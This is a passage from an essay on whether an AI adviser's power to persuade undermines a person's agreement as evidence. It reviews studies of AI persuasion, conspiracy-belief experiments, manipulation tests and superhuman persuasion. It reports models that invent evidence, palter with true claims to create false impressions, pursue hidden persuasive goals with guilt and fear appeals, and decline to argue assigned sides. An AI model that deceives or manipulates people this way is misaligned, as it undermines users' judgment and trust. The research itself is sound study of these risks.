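Tarsney accepts verdicts like the one on the spirals. He says that an AI might rely on intuitions or other processes with little deliberation and still lead people to wise choices. In his view, what matters is whether they would endorse those choices on informed reflection. His test gives no clear answer about the novel because the novel is publicly available. If the altruist has to read it as part of seeing everything relevant, he will endorse egoism.

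### The circle

Part of the appeal of the persuasion criterion was that designers wouldn't have to write down what is good for people before the AI could help them. If only fair persuasion counts, they have to write down what a good argument is instead. If they could do this completely, even for arguments about how to live, the AI could apply the standard itself and report which plan the good arguments support. It would still need the nurse's consent, but convincing her would add no evidence that the plan was right. If the standard has gaps, an AI that searches for arguments that will convince her will tend to find bad ones that the standard allows, much as a search for appealing plans finds tricks.

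The designers can't solve this problem by letting the nurse set the standard for good arguments. An unrestricted persuader could convince her that its arguments were good as easily as it could convince her of the plan. The designers could ask what a wiser version of her would count as a good argument, but they would need the same standard to decide which changes make her wiser. Arbital acknowledges that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and "value-laden".

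Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain the appeal, though it says the patterns are a bit like happiness. It also warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that produced the being. But he needs to know whether to trust that process, and he isn't convinced there is a fact about whether he should. He thinks a person has to choose how much authority to give to the people they might become.

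A defender of the repair can reply that it is less circular than this suggests, because people can often recognise a good argument without knowing its conclusion in advance. In another of Arbital's examples, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments are a good way to settle it. Carlsmith, too, grants that independent standards help where they exist. If a fiery orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, something has gone wrong. Much of the nurse's decision can also be tested against independent standards, because she or someone else can check the course fees, the wages, the visa rules and what the work would do to her back.

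A partial standard can therefore make her agreement stronger evidence that a plan is good. Suppose half the plans an adviser might propose are good. Half of the bad ones fail on things people can check, such as money and health, and the other half fail because they don't suit what she cares about. If the adviser can persuade her to accept 99% of good plans and 97% of bad ones, her agreement is almost no evidence that a plan is good. Now suppose a check on the adviser's factual claims cuts its success rate to 20% for plans that fail on checkable things, and changes nothing else. She would then accept 58.5% of all bad plans. The likelihood ratio of her agreement rises from 1.02 to 1.7, and the chance that a plan she accepts is good rises from about 50% to 63%. But about five in six of the bad plans she still accepts don't suit what she cares about.

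A standard is hardest to find for those plans. Wei Dai has asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish philosophy optimised for persuasion from correct or well-intentioned philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. Trainers could check the answers in mathematics, but philosophers have no agreed way to check answers in philosophy. The person Dai was debating expected AI systems to reason about philosophy as people do, and didn't think the lack of a ground truth made much difference. Dai found this plausible, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident enough of it to stop worrying.

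Dai's opponent also suggested that an AI could warn its user about a one-sided letter by pointing out that a different letter would have convinced the user of the opposite. This is the efficacy test again, applied by an AI. Dai replied that people are liable to fall for bad counterarguments too, so there would always be a persuasive case for the other side and the AI would always give the warning. The warning therefore couldn't help the user tell good philosophy from bad.

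### Comparing an AI with a citizens' assembly

People who can't agree on a standard for arguments may still trust the same process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about some policies and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. The paper proposes that an AI's influence on people's views should resemble the influence of such a poll. People who disagree about which way an AI should move opinion could still accept this benchmark.

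The researchers took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls had 2,460 participants and covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each of them to one of twelve topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Three quarters of these recruits discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

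On average, opinion moved in the same direction as it had in the polls. The relationship was statistically significant for the questions about US policy (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. The six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, such as how compelling and enjoyable its answers were.

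The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but barely changed after the AI conversations. Opinions on each question also drew closer together in the polls. After the conversations they were slightly more spread out, but this increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views would have.

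These findings are mildly reassuring about chatbots that have no reason to favour one side, but they don't show that the models used good arguments. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. The averages could also match even if the model had misled many individuals in opposite directions.

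The benchmark is also partly circular. It assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection, and that a different random sample would have changed in roughly the same way. Experts still choose what goes into the briefing materials, so the citizens, like the nurse, hear facts that someone else has selected. The polls also go out of date, and all the participants in the polls and the experiment were American.

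Kroner Dale and colleagues don't regard a perfect match as the ideal, but they treat a missing or negative relationship as a reason for concern. They also say that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the benchmark. This seems right, since a model trained to reproduce the polls' results could learn to move people to the expected answers by whatever means worked.

The benchmark is of little direct use to the nurse. Nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether she should build boats, and even if a sample of citizens agreed that she should, they would know less about her than she does. Hewitt and colleagues also note that an AI might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by giving people information that moves them in the opposite direction from the poll. One reason for letting an AI persuade people was that it might suggest good options they would never find on their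 own, and comparing its advice with what citizens conclude would make those suggestions look suspicious.

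## How persuasive are AI systems today, and does truth give them an advantage?

If people found false claims much harder to accept than true ones, the nurse's agreement would be good evidence however the adviser had won it, and nobody would need a citizens' assembly or a definition of fair argument to interpret it. Researchers can test whether people do by having an AI argue for true claims and for false ones, and counting how often it succeeds with each. The success rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones is the likelihood ratio of an agreement. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead measure how far an AI moves people's opinions on average, which shows how persuasive it is but not how strongly an agreement supports the claim.

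### Into a conspiracy theory and out of it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an updated version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after the model had argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The model was allowed to make things up in every study except the third.

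The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o and 814 new participants, belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant with either version, so on average truth gave the model no clear advantage. Participants in the first study also thought the arguments for the theories were stronger than the arguments against them.

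One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered it to 10%. Most people changed less, but in the same pattern. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, which left people more sceptical than at the start. An AI could therefore move the same people one way and then the other, even though they had learned before the second conversation that the first had misled them.

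We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the average shifts, because we need to know how many people's belief rose past the level that counts as acceptance. Participants began at about 55, so an average rise of 13.6 points could mean that everyone became slightly more inclined to believe the theory, and perhaps nobody accepted it. It could also mean that 30% became certain and nobody else changed.

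In Costello and colleagues' first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. If we count a shift of that size as being persuaded, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 70%. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in their fourth study. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because people who start above the middle of a scale have more room to move down than up. Still, the result is encouraging for the persuasion criterion, because the nurse's change of mind about her whole working life is also large.

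### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to measure directly how often persuasion succeeds. They had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions each, on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. About a fifth of the participants worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or another participant, who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

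People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Those who talked to Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, which means that they chose the wrong answer 44.9% of the time. These figures are enough to calculate how much an agreement is worth when the persuader is equally likely to be on either side:

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer both agree on is right |
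|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 | 65% |
| None (working alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 | 70% |

The last row shows how often people chose the right or wrong answer unaided. Answers that people accepted from Claude were less likely to be right than these unaided answers. Claude also persuaded people more often than humans did, but its extra success was mostly with wrong answers, so agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreement with a human. People who disagreed with Claude chose the right answer about 76% of the time.

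Liu and colleagues also report how often people complied with each persuader, and these figures differ somewhat from the accuracy figures but have the same implication. People complied with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio for human persuaders was 2.4. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a partly different set of questions, people working alone got 75.3% right. Their accuracy was 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one, so the ratio fell from 3.0 without persuasion to 2.0 with it.

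Whether truth had an advantage in the quiz depends on how we count. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it didn't. But far more people would have answered correctly than incorrectly without Claude, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Assuming nobody moved away from the answer Claude argued for, it corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. By that measure, Claude was nearly twice as persuasive when it told the truth.

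This advantage may have come from what people already knew. Someone who answers a trivia question correctly often remembers the answer, whereas someone who gets it wrong is often guessing and has little reason to resist persuasion. The nurse would probably resist a false claim about her sister or her patients, whom she knows well, much better than one about the boatbuilding trade, which she knows almost nothing about.

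People also became harder to mislead during the quiz. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong about something they knew, and trusted it less afterwards. But Claude couldn't choose when to mislead them. An adviser with that choice could be accurate about everything the nurse can check and mislead her only about the rest.

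### Do rules about honesty and fairness help?

In their third study, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues tested a simple safeguard by telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before. When it argued for one, belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguing for the truth now shifted belief more than twice as far as arguing against it, though this compares average shifts and is not a likelihood ratio.

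The rule worked partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was meant to promote a theory, it didn't argue for it. In those conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for a theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as it had been without the rule, even though the share of its claims that were clearly false had fallen from 22.8% to 5.9%.

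An AI can promote a false theory with claims that are mostly true. In Costello and colleagues' second study, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly as much as the average conversation. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Yudkowsky's speaker does this when he reports only the coin flips that came up heads.

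The fourth study tested four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence, on 1,272 people. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 17.1 when arguing against them. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. Lying more didn't make a model more convincing. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, but Claude was better at promoting them.

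GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations when instructed to promote it, and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points. This is a large advantage for truth, but it came from which side the model argued. The people who talked to GPT-5.2 were no better at judging arguments than the people who talked to Grok.

Participants favoured the truth more clearly in what they would say publicly. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models were told to argue for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points each with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2,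 which mostly argued against the theory anyway, it fell by 20.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that could damage their reputation. The posts were only an exercise, but similar caution might make the nurse hesitate to resign even after she had privately come to like the plan.

A rule against manipulation seems to limit an AI's power to persuade less than one might hope. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards that presented mostly one side. The other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as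 appeals to guilt and fear, in one of these groups, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs at about the same rate, and more often than the cards did. Both also made people more willing to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, although the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

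Results on the other topics were mixed. Both versions of the model persuaded more people than the cards did to switch to the promoted investment fund and to stake their bonus money on their choice. On supplements, only the manipulative version persuaded more people than the cards did to switch, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model dull and repetitive, and the cards were also unusually convincing in that part of the study, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

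We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from this study, because the funds and supplements were imaginary and neither choice was correct. But the policy results fit Armstrong's suspicion that an AI may keep most of its power to persuade even when limited to acceptable methods.

### Large numbers of facts

Political questions don't have agreed right answers either, but research on them has shown a good deal about how AI persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model, for nine minutes on average. The AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over all the models and methods they tried and measured against people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

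The experiment varied the models and their instructions to find out what increases this figure:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time (open models) | +2.3 points |
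| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 points |

Personal information had only a small effect in this study, but the models had just a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and sometimes a few facts such as age and party. The nurse's adviser gets much of its material from her letters, and years of private correspondence might or might not help much more.

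Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Models instructed to give information persuaded people more than models instructed to retell stories or appeal to moral values. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, it was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies, a small agreement search, reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

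The false claims were probably a side effect rather than the reason the AI was persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A model producing as many relevant claims as possible may run out of accurate ones. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

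We can't use these results to judge how strongly people's agreement with an AI indicates that it is right, because they don't compare how well it persuades people of true and false conclusions. They do show that rewarding an AI for persuading people can make it less accurate, even though nobody asked it to lie and the lies don't make it more persuasive.

### Is AI better at this than people?

People have always had to deal with skilled persuaders, and agreement has still been worth something. An AI no more persuasive than a good salesperson would give the nurse no new reason to distrust her own judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results varied a great deal between studies, and features of the studies explained about 82% of this variation.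 For example, conversations worked better than single messages, and models based on GPT-4 did better than those in the Claude 3 family.

The strongest evidence that AI has become more persuasive than humans comes from long conversations with newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

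| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, so it doesn't add up in quite the same way as the others.)

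For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual human was still 4 points below the AI's average.

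The AI's advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the advantage of current models comes from supplying far more reasons in a quarter of an hour than any human can type, not from insights into people's minds that a champion debater lacks.

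Participants were bad at telling whether those reasons were true. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If listeners can't tell the two apart and are persuaded by the number of claims, truth helps a persuader only if it is easier to find many true claims for a true conclusion than to find or invent as many for a false one. That may well be so for a human debater with a deadline, but it makes much less difference for a model that can produce 37 claims in fourteen minutes.

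The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. So the AI's advantage extended to decisions as well as opinions, at least when the decision cost no more than a pound.

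One result comes closer than the averages to measuring acceptance. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But the persuaders argued for only one side of each policy, and none of the policies was simply true or false. We know roughly how often the AI won over an opponent, but not how often it would have succeeded when arguing for the opposite view, so we have only one of the two rates needed for the likelihood ratio.

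### From shifting an opinion to persuading anyone of anything

None of these systems was an unrestricted persuader. More than half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after an AI had argued for it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong quiz answer, it failed more often than it succeeded, although each question had only two answers and many people were unsure. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for fifteen minutes of text, but someone who moves from 30 to 43 still disagrees.

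The experiments also used claims on which people were likely to change their minds. Costello and colleagues asked for theories that participants were uncertain about, and the debaters picked policies they thought would be easy to argue for. Armstrong's condition covers any belief and any human. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether an AI could convince the nurse that she has never had a sister, or that she should give her savings to a stranger. An average over thousands of people can't show this either, because some people are much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of their participants and 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

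Most participants were strangers paid to take part. They had little to lose by changing their minds about, say, a tax policy in an online study, and they didn't have to explain the change to a friend. People whose job and flat depend on a decision might check more of what an AI tells them. On the other hand, the nurse went to her adviser for help, which may make her more willing to listen than someone reading political arguments for about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders that messages between people who already know and trust each other can be unusually effective. Neither the human experts nor the AI had that advantage, but an adviser that someone has talked to every day for a year might.

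We can also learn little from a single short conversation about what repeated ones would do. The effects might build up over weeks, or people might learn to resist, as they began to do in the quiz. The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had discussed Save the Children got a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave.

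Because persuasion fades, a waiting period looks more useful here than it did for an AI that changes people's values. If the nurse had to confirm her decision ten months later without talking to the adviser again, most of the effect of one conversation might be gone. But if the plan goes ahead on the day she agrees, she will have sold her flat before her enthusiasm fades. Waiting would make her agreement better evidence that the plan is good only if persuasion towards bad plans faded faster than persuasion towards good ones, and neither follow-up tested this.

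The models in these studies date from between 2023 and early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. None of them spent an hour with a person whose private letters it had read. So the results don't show the limit of what an AI adviser could do, but they show that agreement can become weak evidence long before a persuader can get people to agree to anything. In the quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed people's accuracy by only 12 to 15 points, and that was enough to bring the likelihood ratio below that of people answering alone.

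The ratio is much harder to measure for plans like the nurse's. Liu and colleagues had an answer key for trivia, and Costello and colleagues could check conspiracy theories against the public record. To find out how often an AI can talk people into bad careers, researchers would first have to know which careers would be bad for those people. They could ask people ten years later how things had turned out, but the AI might have changed the values those people use to judge.

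## Does greater-than-human persuasive power change the argument?

The AI that beat champion debaters won by only a few points, and only when it could write more and faster than they could. People who worry about superhuman persuasion have a much more persuasive AI in mind. Some of their critics say that such an AI would raise no new question, because humans have always talked each other into disasters. Others doubt that anyone could build one.

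### Orators and preachers

The worry about skilled persuaders dates back about 2,400 years. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the orator Gorgias describes going with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery. Gorgias persuaded them when the doctor couldn't, using only rhetoric. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose the orator.

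The same skill therefore persuades sick people to accept treatment they need and a city to appoint a physician who can't treat anyone. Gorgias defends his art by comparing it with boxing, arguing that a city has no reason to expel boxing teachers when a man they trained hits his father. This is a fair defence of teaching rhetoric, but it doesn't help the assembly, which can't tell whether an orator is using his skill well or badly.

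In Plato's account, Socrates replies by getting Gorgias to agree that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only to people who know nothing about medicine, not to other doctors. So how much a listener's agreement is worth depends on what the listener knows. The nurse knows enough to judge what her adviser says about hospital wards, but not what it says about boatyards. Socrates then asks whether orators have the same advantage on questions of good and bad. That would be more serious, because people who doubt their own judgment about medicine can ask a doctor, but it isn't clear whom the nurse could ask about how to live.

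Modern persuaders have led people into far worse decisions. In November 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by an American religious movement, the Peoples Temple. Nearly all died of poison that their leader, Jim Jones, had told them to take. Many were children, and armed guards stood by, so persuasion was only part of the cause. But Jones had first persuaded hundreds of adults to leave the United States and live under his authority.

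In 2017, several commenters under *Hacking humans* thought Armstrong was describing something just as familiar. One wrote that his post would be trivial if it used "human" instead of "AI". Another doubted that an AI would be charismatic just because it is a computer, and argued that it could beat charismatic humans only if it understood our social feelings better than we do. The AI that later beat the debaters seems to have needed speed more than insight into anyone's feelings.

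The commenters were right that the problem is older than AI, but this doesn't support the persuasion criterion. Nobody would conclude that a decision was right because Jim Jones could get people to agree to it.

### The most convincing argument for anyone

Armstrong replied to these commenters that an AI might get the effects of brainwashing by methods that people regard as safe. Jones needed years, a remote settlement and followers who depended on him for everything, and relatives could see those things and be alarmed. If a polite twenty-minute conversation, which alarms nobody, could do as much as years at Jonestown, people would lose the warning signs they now rely on, even if the final effect were no worse than what human persuaders have achieved.

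Wei Dai has imagined a system that lets a user enter any conclusion, including a moral one, and describe an audience. The system then writes the argument for that conclusion that the audience would find most convincing. Dai thought people would then be unable to join any discussion, online or offline, without risking having their values hijacked.

Human persuaders are less flexible than Dai's system would be. Jones's skill was in getting people to follow him, and a lawyer who can argue either side of a case needs time to prepare and has to address twelve jurors at once. Dai's system would write for one person and would argue for any choice as readily as for any other. It would give the nurse the best possible case for building boats if the boatbuilding school used it, or for staying if her hospital did. If she found the argument convincing, she could infer only that somebody had wanted to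 convince her.

People who discussed the idea with Dai disagreed about how to defend against such a system. One compared it to a very big gun, which is dangerous but has no aims of its own. This person argued that people can deal with guns without solving any philosophy, and could likewise avoid contact with whatever makes people irrational. Another thought it might become risky, within our lifetimes, for a web browser to display sentences from strangers without checking them. Dai asked how the browser would know whom to trust, since the system might already have won over the user's friends and advisers.

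Another writer wondered whether most people already live in this world. Someone who regularly loses arguments to cleverer people may sensibly stop judging arguments and consider instead whether the speaker seems friendly. This describes Gorgias's crowd well, and it suggests that Dai's system would only increase an old danger. But Socrates could still count on the doctors not to be swayed. A system that found the most convincing argument for each listener would also tailor its arguments to doctors, so even experts might be swayed as the crowd was.

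*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult's ability to get a child to act against the child's interests. The adult may know more, reason better, manipulate more skillfully and be willing to ignore ethical limits.

Adults can't persuade children of everything, and may fail to persuade a four-year-old to go to bed. But the same four-year-old may believe that a fairy pays for lost teeth because adults told her so, which is also why she believes what they say about dentists. On subjects outside her experience, her beliefs are evidence of what adults have told her, not of what is true. Her parents would never decide whether an operation was good for her by seeing whether they could talk her into it.

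Bengio and colleagues also point out that people's defences against manipulation developed against other people. A superintelligent AI might find strategies that nobody is prepared for, just as AI systems found Go moves that the best human players had not imagined. The comparison is imperfect because a Go program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. One LessWrong commenter argued that AI persuasion has not improved since GPT-4o because developers have no easy way to measure which replies persuade people, so they cannot train for it.

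The evidence is against this commenter, since Hackenburg and colleagues made models more convincing by selecting their most persuasive replies. A chatbot company with millions of users could collect far more data than those researchers had. Still, a measured shift in opinion is a much noisier signal than a win at Go, so progress may be slower than it was in Go.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that stories about gullible crowds underrate ordinary people, a case he made in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* and explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He notes that the idea of a gullible public goes back to ancient Greece, where it gave people a reason to ignore popular opinion. Plato, who was critical of democracy, had this motive for making the assembly look foolish.

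Mercier begins with the evolutionary argument that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners gain from it on average. If listening usually harmed them, listeners would evolve to stop, just as animals in caves can lose their sight. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other, and they generally ignore it when a person points to help them find something. Humans accept much more information from one another. Mercier thinks they can do so without losing out overall because they check what they hear and whom they hear it from, which he calls "open vigilance".

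On this view, politicians, preachers and advertisers rarely cause large changes in public opinion. Mercier thinks people's main mistake today is rejecting accurate information. People who believe that an American election was fraudulent, for example, have heard the correct account and dismissed it.

The evolutionary argument shows that listening benefited our ancestors on average, given the speakers they had, but it doesn't show how people would do against a new kind of speaker. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised this objection, pointing out that people evolved to choose healthy food and then food scientists invented Doritos. Mercier agreed that the environment has changed, but he thought the damage was smaller than one might expect, since even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. However, a daily error of 10% in the same direction is enough to make someone overweight,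 and a small bias in an adviser someone consults every day could add up too.

Mercier's point about mass persuasion also applies less well to conversation. He says people are sensibly stubborn towards the media because they often can't tell where the information comes from and can't argue back. With colleagues, friends and family, he thinks they mostly change their minds when they should. The nurse can question her AI adviser for an hour, so she may be as open to its arguments as to a friend's, even if she has had no chance to learn whether it deserves that.

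Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, also stresses conversation, but he doubts that AI has superhuman skill. Conversation persuades people better than broadcasting does, and until recently it required a human persuader. He thinks that if AI disrupts persuasion, it will do so by making ordinary conversation available on a huge scale. In the studies he discusses, he says, the models did not clearly do better than a static message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, a common kind of static message.

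Mercier's evidence most favours the persuasion criterion in experiments with trick questions in logic and mathematics. Most people get these questions wrong and are sure they are right, but they change their minds quite easily when someone shows them a good argument for the correct answer. The correct answer has a large advantage in such cases because it can be proved, but nobody can prove to the nurse that she should build boats.

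### How persuasive is "superhuman"?

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "superhuman persuasion". Some sceptics take it to mean the power to persuade anyone of anything, which they understandably find hard to believe. One LessWrong commenter rejected the idea for a year and a half, picturing normal talk that magically produced agreement. Then a friend explained that other people also counted blackmail, bribery, deception and even drugs.

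Another commenter thought that superhuman persuasion was possible too. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders have an almost magical effect on some listeners. Each of them fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to somebody, so a system with all of their abilities could succeed with most people. For example, if ten such persuaders could each win over a fifth of the population, and their successes were independent, 89% of people would be susceptible to at least one of them.

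Each of the ten persuaders was promoting something different, and some of a cult leader's followers were already looking for one. A system that could imitate all ten might win 89% of people over to one or another of ten causes, but that doesn't show it could win them over to a cause of its own choosing.

Yudkowsky had suggested, apparently as a joke, that someone should promise to settle a bet as "no" unless an AI could persuade him to settle it as "yes". In June 2025, a man who writes the newsletter of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, tried this with human persuaders, to have something to compare AI with. He promised to try very hard to settle the bet as "no", and he allowed any method except violence and other crimes. People offered him cat pictures, threatened to give him bad ratings and wrote him long messages every day, and one user threatened to cut off his own toes.

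The writer would have put his chance of holding out at about 80%, but at the end of the month he settled the bet as "yes". By then, participants had promised about $4,000 to charity, and the most persistent of them had told him about a side bet with his son. The writer concluded that the leading AI systems were not yet superhuman persuaders. A reader pointed out that the experiment couldn't show this because no AI had taken part, and thought it mainly showed how little it took to persuade the writer.

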